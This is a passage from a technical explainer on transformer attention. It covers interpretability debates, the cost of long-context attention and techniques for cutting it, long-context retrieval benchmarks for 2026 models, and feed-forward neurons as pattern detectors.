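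Jain and Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changed when they removed the word. When they shuffled the weights or constructed a very different set, the prediction often barely changed. They argued that if two heat maps highlight different words but fit the same prediction equally well, neither shows why the network made it.

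In their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had constructed the alternative weights separately for each example, with the rest of the network frozen, so the weights didn't come from any trained model. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete networks to match the original predictions with different weights, then fed both sets of weights to a simpler network that processes each word on its own. The simpler network did better with the original weights, so they did contain information about which words mattered for the task. On some datasets, however, equal weights for all words worked about as well as learned ones, so the learned weights could explain little there.

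The disagreement was partly about what "explanation" means. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that a heat map may be one of several reasonable accounts of a prediction. Jain and Wallace wanted to know what the prediction depended on. Transformers give more reasons for caution on that question than the networks of 2019 did.

One reason a weight can mislead is that it leaves out the length of the vector it multiplies, which Ferrando and colleagues recommend taking into account. For example, a sink with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a word with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 3 contributes 0.30. A heat map of the weights would make the sink look nine times as important, though the word contributes over three times as much.

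Attention weights can also mislead because, after the first layer, the vector at a token no longer describes only that token. For example, a heat map of the main agreement head in pythia-1b would make it look as if the verb depends on the preposition, when the preposition's vector only holds a copy of whether the subject is singular or plural.

A head may not matter for a task even if its attention weights are easy to interpret. Induction heads have a very recognizable attention pattern, but few-shot learning in larger models depends little on them. Yin and Steinhardt showed this by removing heads, since it could not be seen from the weights alone.

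Interventions give stronger evidence because they show how changing one thing affects the prediction. The simplest is to delete a word from the input and measure how much the probability of the next token changes. This tests the word's influence through all heads and layers together. Removing a head tests whether the prediction depends on that head. Replacing the head's output with its output from another sentence, as in the pythia-1b experiments, can also show what information the head carries.

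Interventions can mislead too. Setting a head's output to zero may give later layers an input unlike anything in training, and the resulting damage may come more from that unusual input than from the loss of the head's normal function. Researchers therefore often substitute the head's average output. A small effect is also hard to interpret, because backup heads may have compensated.

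## The cost of comparing every pair of words, and the shortcuts

Most attention weight falls on nearby tokens and sinks, but a head has to score the current token and every earlier one before softmax can assign the weights. With the causal mask, a text of n tokens needs n(n + 1)/2 scores per head. The nine-token example needs 45, a text of 1,000 tokens needs 500,500, and one of 2,000 tokens needs 2,001,000. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of scores, because there are twice as many queries and each is scored against twice as many keys on average.

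Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. Its context window, the longest text it can take into account, is 131,072 tokens. A text that fills the window requires about 8.8 trillion scores. The rest of the model processes each token separately, so its work only doubles when the text doubles, and it makes up most of the work in short texts. By a rough count, attention needs as much arithmetic as everything else in Llama-3.1-8B once a token has about 30,000 others before it. For the last token in a full window, attention needs more than four times as much as everything else.

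This was not a problem in 2017. Vaswani and colleagues pointed out that an attention layer needs less computation than a recurrent one as long as the text has fewer tokens than each vector has numbers. Their system translated single sentences and used vectors of 512 numbers. Llama-3.1-8B's vectors have 4,096 numbers, but its window holds 131,072 tokens, so by the same comparison an attention layer needs 32 times as much computation as a recurrent one when the window is full.

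### Reading a prompt and writing a reply

A model processes all the tokens of a prompt together, and the attention work in this step grows with the square of the prompt's length. The model then writes the reply one token at a time. Each new token has one query per head, which the model compares with the keys of the earlier tokens, so doubling the text only doubles the attention work per new token.

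This works only if the model keeps the earlier keys and values instead of recomputing them at every step. The mask makes that possible, since later tokens never change the vectors of earlier ones. Engineers call the stored keys and values the key-value cache. Llama-3.1-8B stores eight keys and eight values per token in each layer, which takes

32 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes

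The cache for a full window of 131,072 tokens therefore needs about 17 GB, slightly more than the model's weights at the same precision. For a "million-token" window, usually 1,048,576 tokens, the cache would need 137 GB.

The cache also slows down generating text, because the processor has to read the whole cache, along with all the weights, from memory for each new token. At 3.3 terabytes a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100 graphics processor, this takes at least 5 milliseconds per token for the weights and another 5 for a full cache. A company serving many users can read the weights once for all of them, but each conversation needs its own cache.

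Developers have several ways to cut these costs, and most of them make distant words harder to use.

### Exact attention with less memory traffic

The exception is FlashAttention, a widely used method that gives the same result as the ordinary formula. A simple program would build the whole table of scores, write it to main memory and read it back. For one head and 131,072 tokens, that table takes 34 GB at 2 bytes per score. FlashAttention instead goes through the keys in blocks that fit into the processor's small, fast internal memory. For each query, it keeps a running sum of the exponentials and a running sum of the values multiplied by those exponentials.

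In the worked example, suppose the first block holds "keys" and "cabinet". The running sums are then 61.99 and (54.60, 7.39). The second block, with "by" and "door", adds 3.72 and (0, 2.72), bringing the sums to 65.71 and (54.60, 10.11). Dividing the second sum by the first gives (0.83, 0.15), the same output as before.

With such methods, the model can still use every distant word, but it also still makes every comparison and stores the full cache. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Training-Inference Consistent Segmented Execution for Long-Context LLMs* that these methods only reduce constant factors, which is often not enough for very long texts. Their model processes text in segments and retrieves a limited number of older keys and values. While reading 128,000 tokens, it needed about a sixth of the peak memory of full attention with FlashAttention.

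### Shared and compressed keys and values

Llama-3.1-8B shrinks its cache by dividing the 32 heads in each layer into groups of four, with each group sharing one set of keys and values. This reduces a full cache from 69 GB to 17 GB. Every distant token still has its own entry, and the four heads in a group can attend to different tokens because their queries differ.

Multi-head latent attention instead stores one shorter vector per token, from which the model can reconstruct the keys and values of all heads. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), an industry analysis, this method saves computation when the model writes but adds some when it reads a prompt. The method therefore suits long chains of reasoning better than agent tasks, in which the model reads a lot and writes little.

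Layers can also share keys and values. *HySparse2* (2026) describes a model whose later layers reuse those of earlier ones, so only half of the model has to run to build the cache for a prompt.

The Chinese company DeepSeek also merges neighbouring tokens. Its report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes layers that combine every 128 tokens into one entry, which serves as both key and value. Each entry is a weighted average, with weights the model computes from the tokens. A text of about a million tokens becomes 8,192 entries, few enough for each query to attend to all of them. Other layers merge tokens in steps of four. Both kinds of layer keep the most recent 128 tokens uncompressed.

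Merging loses detail about distant words. If "keys" is far back, it may share an entry with 127 neighbours, and a head can't give it more weight without giving them more too. The information that "keys" is plural may also be lost in the averaging. The four-token entries lose less detail, which is presumably why DeepSeek alternates between the two sizes.

### Sliding windows

With a sliding window, each token attends only to a fixed number of the most recent tokens. The number of comparisons then grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the model can delete keys and values that have left the window. If every layer of Llama-3.1-8B had a window of 4,096 tokens, its cache would stop growing at 0.54 GB.

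A word outside the window can still influence the prediction through a relay. In the first layer, a token about 4,096 places after "keys" copies the plural signal into its own vector. In the second layer, a token another 4,096 places on copies it from there. Over 32 layers, the signal could travel

32 × 4,096 = 131,072 tokens

DeepSeek relies on the same limit when it restores a saved conversation. Its largest model has 61 layers, each with a window of 128 tokens, so recomputing the last 7,808 tokens is enough to rebuild the recent entries if the compressed ones are still in storage.

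The relay is much weaker than direct attention. To cover the full distance, every layer has to copy the signal from the far edge of its window, so no layer can do anything else with it. The heads also have to pass the signal on long before the text shows that it will matter. Each copy mixes in information from other tokens. If 90% of the signal survived each step, only about 3% would remain after 32 steps. Later weights could amplify what remained, but they would also amplify some of the information mixed in from other tokens.

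Oskin tested a model that had not been trained for this. He restricted attention in Llama-3.1-8B to the most recent 8,192 tokens, though its layers could in principle still relay information across twice the model's full window. The restricted model scored 14.8 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, compared with 69.9 for full attention. A model trained with windows from the start might learn to relay more. Even so, developers usually keep some layers that attend to the whole text, as Google did in Gemma 4.

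### Selecting a few earlier tokens

Sparse attention keeps every token available but attends to only a few of them at a time. DeepSeek's version adds an indexer, a small set of extra heads that give each earlier entry s a rough score for the current token t:

I(t, s) = Σ w_h · max(0, q_h · k_s)

The sum runs over the indexer's heads, q_h is a head's query, k_s is the entry's indexer key, and w_h is a weight the model computes from the current token. The model then runs ordinary attention on the highest-scoring entries. DeepSeek-V4-Pro selects 1,024 of the roughly 262,000 four-token entries in a million-token text.

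The indexer still compares every token with all earlier entries, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. Each comparison takes little computation because the indexer uses small vectors and low-precision numbers. The indexer also has to learn what to select, so DeepSeek trained the smaller V4-Flash with full attention on the first trillion tokens, then trained the indexer briefly before switching to sparse attention.

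The indexer can skip a distant word at one token and select it at the next. Methods that delete old entries to save memory don't allow this. But selection alone doesn't shrink the cache, because the model still has to store every entry.

Accuracy depends heavily on how a method selects which parts of the context to read. *OpenAttention* (2026) compares several methods that read about 3% of the stored context. As texts grew from 16,000 to 96,000 tokens, average accuracy with full attention fell from 87.1 to 78.0, and OpenAttention's own method stayed within 0.7 points of full attention at every length. At 96,000 tokens, three other selection methods scored between 28 and 40.

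Selection can work without an indexer. Oskin kept Llama-3.1-8B's most recent 8,192 tokens and added older sentences that shared unusual words with the request. This raised the RULER score from 14.8 to 70.8, slightly above full attention, though the same method scored 7.7 points below full attention on Mistral-7B. Each query attended to about 25,000 tokens instead of 128,000, but the model generated text only about 1.65 times as fast because the rest of the computation stayed the same.

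### Memories of fixed size

Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a single matrix. It drops softmax, so the output at token t is the sum of all values, each multiplied by its raw score. SemiAnalysis shows how the model can then rearrange the calculation (with vectors written as columns):

o_t = Σ v_i (k_i · q_t) = (Σ v_i k_iᵀ) q_t = S_t q_t

The matrix S_t is the sum in brackets. The model updates it at each token by adding v_t k_tᵀ, and can then discard that token's key and value. The work per new token is the same after ten tokens as after a million. If keys and values have 128 numbers each, S_t has 16,384 numbers per head, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens combined.

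This is again a recurrent network, with a matrix as its state, and it has the same difficulty with distant words. Without the exponential, a good match stands out less. In the worked example, the raw scores 8, 4, 0 and 2 give "keys" 57% of the total instead of 83%.

The stored words also interfere with one another. Suppose all keys have length 1. Looking up the key of token j returns

S k_j = v_j + Σ (k_i · k_j) v_i

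where the sum covers all the other tokens. The unwanted sum disappears only if the other keys are at right angles to k_j, and with 128 numbers at most 128 keys can all be at right angles to one another. If keys and values pointed in random directions, with values of equal length, the interference would typically be as large as the wanted value after about 128 tokens and ten times as large after 12,800.

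Newer versions manage the matrix better. The delta rule first looks up what the matrix already returns for the new key and then corrects it:

S_t = S_{t−1} − β_t (S_{t−1} k_t − v_t) k_tᵀ

If β_t = 1 and the key has length 1, looking up k_t afterwards returns exactly v_t, so the new value replaces the old one instead of being added to it. Kimi Delta Attention, which Moonshot AI uses in its Kimi models, also lets parts of the matrix fade at different rates, which makes room for new words but loses information about old ones. A part that keeps 99% of its content at each token loses half in about 69 tokens, while one that keeps 99.99% takes about 6,900.

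Most developers therefore combine linear layers with some full-attention layers, which can still retrieve an exact word from far back. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) found that 2026 hybrids most commonly used full attention in about a quarter of their layers. Only those layers have a growing cache, so this should save about three quarters of the memory. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives that figure for savings in both memory and computation at a million tokens in a Korean model with this ratio.

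Other hybrids pair linear-attention layers with sliding windows. According to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), this keeps memory constant at any length, but no layer has direct access to individual distant words. The paper also notes that linear attention is faster than ordinary attention only from about 8,000 tokens upward.

Fixed-size memories save less in commercial use than the formula suggests. Services often store the cache of a prompt to reuse it when another request starts with the same text. They can cut off an ordinary cache at any token, but they can't remove later tokens from a matrix that has already absorbed them. SemiAnalysis reports that vLLM, a popular program for running models, therefore saves copies of Kimi K3's matrices every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt, so storage still grows with the text.

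### What the leading open models use

Kimi K3 has 69 linear-attention layers and 24 full-attention layers, according to Moonshot AI's official description, *Kimi K3*. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. This model keeps the linear layers but replaces the other 24 with DeepSeek's sparse attention, which selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens, or 0.2% of a million-token text (Raschka, *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*). *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) gives the ratio of linear to full-attention layers in Qwen3.5, and SemiAnalysis names the designs used in GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M3.

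| Model | Maker | Attention design |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | Alternates four-token entries with selection and 128-token entries without |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 69 linear layers, 24 full |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 69 linear layers, 24 sparse |
| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | Three linear layers for each full one |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | DeepSeek's sparse attention |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | Its own sparse attention |
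| Gemma 4 (31B) | Google | 50 sliding-window layers, 10 full |

The developers report large savings. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of its predecessor's computation per new token and 10% of its cache, although the predecessor already used sparse attention. V4-Pro's cache is about 2% of the size of the cache in a common design with eight key-value heads of 128 numbers, which Llama-3.1-8B uses. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Linear 48B A3B Base* reports that the smaller model on which Moonshot first tried the Kimi design writes 6.3 times as fast at a million tokens as it would with full attention. At 128,000 tokens, it reports a 3.98-fold speedup and a RULER score of 84.3.

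Recall at full length is good but imperfect. On MRCR, a test of retrieving information from a text of a million tokens, DeepSeek measured 83.5 for V4-Pro, 76.3 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. V4-Pro's results were stable up to 128,000 tokens and declined beyond that. When DeepSeek switched off V4-Pro's step-by-step reasoning but kept the same attention layers, its score at a million tokens dropped to 44.7. The score therefore depends on much more than the attention design, and without a full-attention version of V4-Pro, nobody can tell how much the compression reduces recall.

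Most makers of closed models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, don't publish their attention designs, so outsiders don't know which of these shortcuts they use. Outsiders can't infer this from the length of the context window either, since DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 both reach a million tokens with very different layers.

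## How well models use distant text

A model may not make good use of all the text its context window can hold. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, for example, accepts about a million tokens. On a test of retrieving one of eight similar passages, it scored 97.3% in texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens but only 36.6% in texts of more than 512,000, according to OpenAI figures on the website CodingFleet. GPT-5.2 had stopped at 256,000 tokens. As *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) points out, the decline beyond that length became apparent only when OpenAI enlarged the window.

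*HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) makes the same distinction between accepting long texts and using them. Some developers had published long-text results for their own models, but few recent models had been run on the same set of tests. Mai and Attia therefore set up a public ranking at Stanford that compares the leading models on five tasks from existing benchmarks.

### Five kinds of test

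Researchers test the use of distant text in several ways, and the results can differ widely. The examples in this table are invented, but each follows the form of a common test:

| Kind of test | What the long text contains | What the model has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| One planted fact | "The code for the lighthouse is 4817203", in the middle of a novel | What is the code for the lighthouse? |
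| Several similar facts | Eight requests for a poem about rain, each with a different poem | Repeat the third poem about rain |
| No shared words | "The code for the cat is 5520914", with codes for other things | What is the code for the pet? |
| Multi-step tracing | Thousands of links such as "K7 leads to B2" | Which path goes from K7 to D9? |
| Whole-document reasoning | A complete novel | Why does the narrator change her mind about her brother? |

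Finding one fact planted in a novel, known as the "needle in a haystack" test, is the easiest case. The question repeats a rare word from the sentence that contains the answer, and nothing else in the novel resembles that sentence, so a retrieval head can find it by matching the word.

If a text contains eight similar facts, a question can match all eight, and the model also has to work out which one the question refers to. OpenAI's MRCR v2 (multi-round coreference resolution) tests this with a long conversation containing several requests in the same format. The model must reproduce the reply to one of them, identified by its number.

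Multi-step tracing requires a new search after every step, because each link determines what to look for next. The answer to a question about a whole document may not be in any single passage. Mai and Attia's ranking includes two whole-document tasks, one with multiple-choice questions about books and one with summaries.

Ma and Okazaki found that Llama-3.1-8B's scores varied widely with the kind of task. They tested it on HELMET, a collection of seven types of long-text task. At 128,000 tokens, and before any of their retrieval training, the model scored 95.1 on recalling planted items, 42.7 on questions about long documents and 27.8 on summaries. Each task has its own scoring method, so the gaps between them are only a rough guide. Most of the difficulty was already there at 8,000 tokens, where the average over all seven types was 56.0, compared with 46.4 at 128,000.

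### Facts in the middle of a prompt

In a well-known 2023 paper, *Lost in the Middle*, Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models long prompts containing a question and a set of documents, one of which contained the answer. They varied that document's position and found that the models did best when it was near the beginning or the end, and worse when it was in the middle.

Several researchers then tried to correct this with fixed adjustments to attention based on a token's position. Ye and colleagues think the effect is weaker in newer models, citing Qwen3-8B's strong results on RULER. This evidence is indirect, because a small drop in performance on text in the middle of the input may not show up in an average over many tasks.

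Oskin tested the effect of position more directly by changing the position numbers in Mistral-7B. He planted a code in a long text and tried 25 different changes, such as moving the code to the far end of the trained range. The model found the code in all 7,500 trials. Beyond the trained length of 32,768 tokens, it found the code 96% of the time at 60,000 tokens back, but only 21% of the time at 100,000.

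Distance alone did not stop this model from finding a single fact within the length it was trained on. The experiment doesn't rule out every effect of position, because a passage in the middle of a text also has different passages before and after it, and Oskin didn't move those.

### Scores at up to a million tokens

OpenAI's models improved quickly during 2026 on the version of MRCR with eight similar passages. The results for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are from CodingFleet, and those for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are from Küstür (2026), *GPT-6 Astra güvenlik testinde yüzde 100 yaptı, OpenAI yeni bir eşiği aştı*, a Turkish news article on Astra's release.

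| Length of text in tokens | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K–8K | 97.3% | 98.1% | – | – |
| 64K–128K | 86.0% | 83.1% | – | – |
| 128K–256K | 79.3% | 87.5% | – | – |
| 256K–512K | 57.5% | 81.5% | 91.5% | 100% |
| 512K–1M | 36.6% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 96.3% |

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, with a context window of 1,050,000 tokens. Based on this result, Willison, who reviews new models on his blog, thinks OpenAI may have overcome a long-standing problem. That seems right for this type of test. But small differences in the table mean little. For example, GPT-5.5 scored higher at 128,000 to 256,000 tokens than at half that length, probably by chance rather than because longer texts help.

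OpenAI also compared GPT-5.5 with two competitors, which both scored far lower at the longest lengths. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.9% at 128,000 to 256,000 tokens and 26.3% above 512,000. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.2% and 32.2% at the same lengths. Yet DeepSeek measured 76.3 for the same Gemini model on MRCR at a million tokens. The two companies probably used different versions of the test or different mixes of lengths, so MRCR scores are comparable only within the same set of measurements.

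GraphWalks, another OpenAI benchmark, fills the window with links between points. In one part, the model lists every point that leads directly to a given point (its "parents"). In another, it follows links outwards from a starting point for several steps. The score, called F1, drops both when the model leaves out correct points and when it adds wrong ones. Agentpedia, a website about AI coding tools, reports these scores for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and the earlier Opus 4.8:

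| GraphWalks task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Following links, 256K tokens | 91.1 | 85.9 |
| Following links, 1M tokens | 79.4 | 68.1 |

On the parents task, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens, so it could find almost all the direct links in a text of that length. It scored 18 points lower when it had to chain those links together.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports one long-text test, ProgramBench, that is much closer to real work. The model receives a finished program and its documentation, and has to write source code for a new program that behaves the same way. It can't use the internet or tools that recover the original code. The programs range from small command-line tools to the SQLite database. On 166 tasks, Fable 5.1's programs passed 87.6% of the hidden checks, compared with 85.4% for Claude Opus 5.

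Anthropic considers ProgramBench a strong measure of long-context coding because the runs used context windows of various lengths, up to the full million tokens. But a model that programs better will pass more checks even if it uses distant text no better, and an agent can reopen a file when it needs a detail from earlier. Anthropic also gives no separate scores for the longest runs, so the results don't show how much performance declines with length.

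### Questions that use different words

Oskin's own experiments expose a weakness that planted-fact tests usually miss. He planted a seven-digit code with a label, along with three other codes in the same format. The question either named the label or described it without sharing any content word with the planted passage. Oskin's illustration is a passage about "the cat" and a question about "the pet". Three models, all with full attention over the whole text, got these shares of the answers right:

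| Question and distance | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description, 1K tokens back | 95% | 89% | 99% |
| Description, 3K back | 72% | 60% | 98% |
| Description, 5K back | 63% | 44% | 84% |
| Description, 20K back | – | 17% | 75% |
| Description, at long range | 7–11% | 9–16% | 0% |
| Exact word, at long range | 89% | 94% | 94% |

Long range means 32,000 tokens for Mistral-7B and 128,000 for the two Llama models. Where the table gives two figures, the lower one is for texts that also included a solved example near the end. Some texts were novels and others were an artificial control text, so comparisons between the models are less reliable than comparisons within a column.

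All three models can match a description to a passage well at 1,000 tokens. The heads that Feucht and colleagues found, which copy words by meaning, may help them do this. The larger model keeps this ability over a much greater distance, but at 128,000 tokens it answered none of the 82 description questions, while still answering 77 of 82 when the question used the exact word.

Oskin tested whether the surrounding text caused the failures. With Mistral-7B, he moved the planted passage to just beyond the most recent 8,192 tokens, where it had less other text to compete with. Correct answers to exact-word questions rose from 20 to 24 out of 25, but the model still got only one right when the question described the passage. With Llama-3.1-8B, he used a separate measure of content to choose which passages to move closer in the same way. The described passage was among those chosen all 27 times,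 but the model never gave its code.

Having the model write down the name of the described thing before answering did help, raising accuracy from 11% to 69% in Mistral-7B and from 16% to 75% in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B found the code in all 59 cases where it had the correct name. The question becomes easy once "cat" is in the recent text, because an attention head can then search for that exact word.

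Oskin compares his result to that of NoLiMa (2025), a benchmark in which the planted sentence shares no words with the question. Performance on NoLiMa also collapses in long texts, so the effect is probably not limited to seven-digit codes.

The scores of the leading models in late 2026 don't show whether those models have the same gap, because exact matching helps on both tests. MRCR questions repeat the wording of the original request, and GraphWalks questions name the point to look for. The gap may be smaller for leading models because they usually reason in writing before they answer, and a model that writes "the pet might be a cat, a dog or a parrot" has done what helped Oskin's models. This should work less well for descriptions that don't suggest a short list of words, such as "the passage where the witness contradicts herself".

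### Competing passages

Two results for Llama-3.1-8B suggest that similar passages can reduce accuracy more than length does. In Oskin's tests with full attention, at 128,000 tokens, the model correctly answered 92% of two-step questions, which require using one planted fact to find the next. But when Ye and colleagues had the model trace a path through a list of links, its accuracy fell from around 60% at 4,000 tokens to below 20% at 16,000.

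The path in Ye and colleagues' analysis had four steps instead of two, but this accounts for little of the difference. If the model gets 92% of two-step questions right and its errors at each step are independent, it gets each step right about 96% of the time and would get all four right about 85% of the time. The surrounding text probably matters more. Oskin's facts were placed in unrelated writing, while every line of the path test is a link that looks like the correct one.

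Errors do compound over a chain of steps, though. A model that finds the right link 90% of the time completes 66% of four-step paths, while one that finds it 67% of the time completes only 20%. A modest decline in retrieval can therefore show up as a large drop in scores on a multi-step test.

Oskin also found out when competition matters. He hid the passage with the code from Mistral-7B while the model processed the first part of the question, then made it visible at a chosen token. These are the results for texts of 32,000 tokens:

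| The passage becomes visible | No competing passages | Three competing passages |
|---|---|---|
| At the label in the question | 16 of 16 | 8 of 8 |
| After the label, one token before the first digit | 14 of 16 | 3 of 8 |
| When the model predicts the first digit | 8 of 16 | 2 of 8 |

These samples are small, but in a larger experiment, with three competitors, the model answered 75 of 81 questions when the passage became visible one token before the label and none when it became visible one token after.

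The model apparently selects between similar passages while it processes the label. The vector at that token then contains information about the selected passage, which later tokens use. If the right passage is missing at that point, the model is unlikely to switch to it later, although the attention formula allows later tokens to attend to it.

### How much of the problem is dilution?

Dilution also contributed to the errors in the path test. Retrieval heads still ranked the right link near the top in most steps, while its ranking in randomly chosen heads dropped much sooner. DySCO, the method of Ye and colleagues, therefore uses retrieval heads to choose which tokens get more weight.

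DySCO has to choose which tokens to emphasize again for every token the model writes, because the relevant link changes as the model moves along the path. In Qwen3-8B, the chosen retrieval heads are all in layers 17 to 20 of 36. The method therefore first runs only the lower half of the model and averages these heads' attention weights, mixing in some of the average from earlier steps so that the selection changes less abruptly. It selects the smallest set of tokens that holds 95% or 97.5% of this average, up to 8,192 tokens. It then runs the whole model with more attention weight on those tokens.

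This adds about 60% to the computation for each new token. With a prompt of 128,000 tokens and an answer of 8,000, it adds only about 4 to 6% to the total, because reading the prompt takes far more computation than writing the answer.

The gains of up to 25% were for Qwen3-8B at 128,000 tokens, compared with the same model using YaRN alone. Ye and colleagues measured them on MRCR and on LongBench v2, a set of harder questions about long documents. They took the retrieval heads from an earlier study that had identified them using ordinary factual questions, so the selection wasn't tailored to these benchmarks.

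A relative gain of 25% would raise a score from 40 to 50, so models still make many errors even with more weight on the tokens that the retrieval heads select. Dilution is also a poor explanation for the results on Oskin's description questions, where moving the passage closer and reducing the competing text made no difference.

### Fewer and wider heads

Retrieval also depends on how a model divides its attention weights among heads. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* compares models whose heads have 128, 256 or 512 numbers per key and value. Models with wider heads have proportionally fewer heads, so the number of weights, the computation and the key-value cache stay the same.

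The researchers trained each model on 100 billion tokens in texts of 4,096 tokens, then on 8 billion tokens in texts of 262,144. The scores below are averages over the 13 RULER tasks at seven lengths from 4,000 to 256,000 tokens:

| Numbers per key and value | 0.6 billion weights | 3 billion weights | 3 billion, after instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 31.3 | 35.9 | 48.3 |
| 256 | 35.5 | 36.7 | 51.8 |
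| 512 | 41.2 | 50.9 | 58.5 |

The widest heads did best at every length, although all the models got worse at the longest lengths. The small model's figures are averages of three training runs, which varied by about 4 to 8 points, while the larger model had only one run of each kind. The advantage of 512 over 128 is consistent enough to take seriously, but its exact size is uncertain. This advantage didn't come with worse results on short tasks. On eight standard tests of reasoning and reading, the 3-billion-weight models averaged 49.7, 48.6 and 50.5.

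Longer keys seem to matter more than longer values. A small model with keys of 512 numbers and values of 128 scored 37.8, while one with the sizes reversed scored 31.3, no better than a model with 128 for both. This suggests that the harder part is picking out the right token among thousands, which a head does using only its queries and keys.

The small models with the narrowest and widest heads each had six or seven retrieval heads. These made up 7% of all full-attention heads in the narrow-head model and about a quarter in the wide-head model, so the wide-head model used a larger share of its attention weights for retrieval. Most of the retrieval heads existed before the training on long texts.

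The researchers also repeated the long-text training with all the attention matrices frozen, so that only other parts, such as the feed-forward layers, could change. This training didn't improve the RULER score of models with heads of 128 numbers, but it raised the score by 4.0 points with heads of 256 and by 7.4 with heads of 512. Training the attention matrices as well added only about two points at each size. Wider heads therefore appear to help mainly because the rest of the network can learn to supply them with better vectors.

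### What training rewards

The training loss hardly reflected those differences in retrieval. Among the small models, the one with heads of 256 numbers had the lowest average loss, but the one with heads of 512 retrieved best. Oskin found a more extreme case in Mistral-7B. When he replaced the keys of distant tokens with keys that identified only the token itself, the loss barely changed, but the model could no longer find any planted codes.

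The likely reason is that a model can predict most tokens from nearby text, so rare failures to retrieve something distant add little to the average loss. Linzen and colleagues raised the same difficulty about subject-verb agreement. Training on the next token does produce retrieval heads, but it does little to make them reliable over 100,000 tokens unless the training texts often require retrieval at that distance.

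More targeted training helps somewhat. Ma and Okazaki compared their retrieval-head training with LongReward, which uses an AI judge's ratings of answers about long texts. For Llama-3.1-8B at 128,000 tokens, their method raised the HELMET average by 2.3 points and LongReward raised it by 0.3, but their method used about 294,000 examples and LongReward used 10,000. With equal numbers of examples, the two methods scored almost the same, at 46.9 and 46.7, and LongReward was slightly ahead at 64,000 tokens.

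Differences between models are much larger than these gains. As input length increased from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B's average HELMET score fell from 56.0 to 51.7, while that of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model of similar size, fell from 43.7 to 25.0. Ma and Okazaki's training raised Olmo's score at 64,000 tokens only to 25.6.

OpenAI's MRCR scores rose even more, from 36.6% for GPT-5.4 to 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra in about half a year. Outsiders don't know OpenAI's designs, so they can't tell how much of the gain came from better attention, more training on long texts or better use of written reasoning.

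## What the rest of the network computes: patterns, facts and plans

After attention brings information to a token, the feed-forward layer that follows does most of the processing of that token's vector. It also has more weights. If the vector has d numbers, attention has 4d² weights per layer and a standard feed-forward layer has 8d², which is two thirds of the total, as Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) point out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*.

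A feed-forward layer multiplies the vector x by one matrix, sets all negative results to zero and multiplies by a second matrix:

FF(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

Here f sets negative numbers to zero (newer models use smoother versions of it). Each row of K and the matching row of V form a neuron. The neuron takes the dot product of x with its row of K. If the result is positive, the neuron multiplies its row of V by that result and adds it to the token's vector.

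Geva and colleagues call these rows keys and values because the formula closely resembles that of attention. But attention computes its keys and values from the current text, while those of a feed-forward layer are weights learned in training and then fixed. The feed-forward layer also has no softmax, so a neuron can stay inactive without needing a sink.

In the worked example, the attention head gave "door" a signal of 0.83 for plural and 0.15 for singular. Suppose one neuron has the key (1, −1) and a value that raises the score of "are". Its dot product with the signal is 0.83 − 0.15 = 0.68, so it activates. A second neuron, with the key (−1, 1) and a value that raises the score of "is", gets −0.68 and stays inactive. The singular signal from "cabinet" and "door" therefore adds nothing to the score of "is". When the subject is "key", the head delivers (0, 0.98), and only the second neuron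 activates.

### What the neurons respond to

Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer transformer with 247 million weights, trained on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. It was far smaller than current chatbots and had no training as an assistant. From its 65,536 feed-forward neurons, they picked ten per layer at random. For each neuron, they found the 25 training passages that made it respond most strongly, and a graduate student in language processing looked for anything the passages had in common. These are some of the results:

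| Layer | Passages with the strongest response |
|---|---|
| 1 | End with the word "substitutes" |
| 6 | Concern the military and end with "base" or "bases" |
| 10 | Describe something as part of a group |
| 13 | End partway through a range of times |
| 16 | Concern television shows |

The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and these patterns covered 65 to 80% of the passages. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were fixed words or phrases, often just a shared last word. A neuron in layer 5, for example, responded to passages ending in "press", whether the word meant pushing a button or the news media. From layer 10 upwards, a neuron's passages more often shared a topic without sharing any words. Removing the last word of a passage also weakened the response less in the upper layers than in the lower ones.

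"Pattern detector", the phrase Geva and colleagues use, describes these neurons well, but a single neuron can detect several patterns. The students found an average of 3.6 per neuron, and they saw only the strongest responses, not the many weaker ones that also affect the output.

The neurons don't simply store which word follows which pattern either. Geva and colleagues converted each neuron's value into a ranking of next words and compared the top word with the word after the passage that activated the neuron most strongly. The two matched for almost no neurons in the lower layers and for at most 3.5% in the upper ones, which is still thousands of times more than chance.

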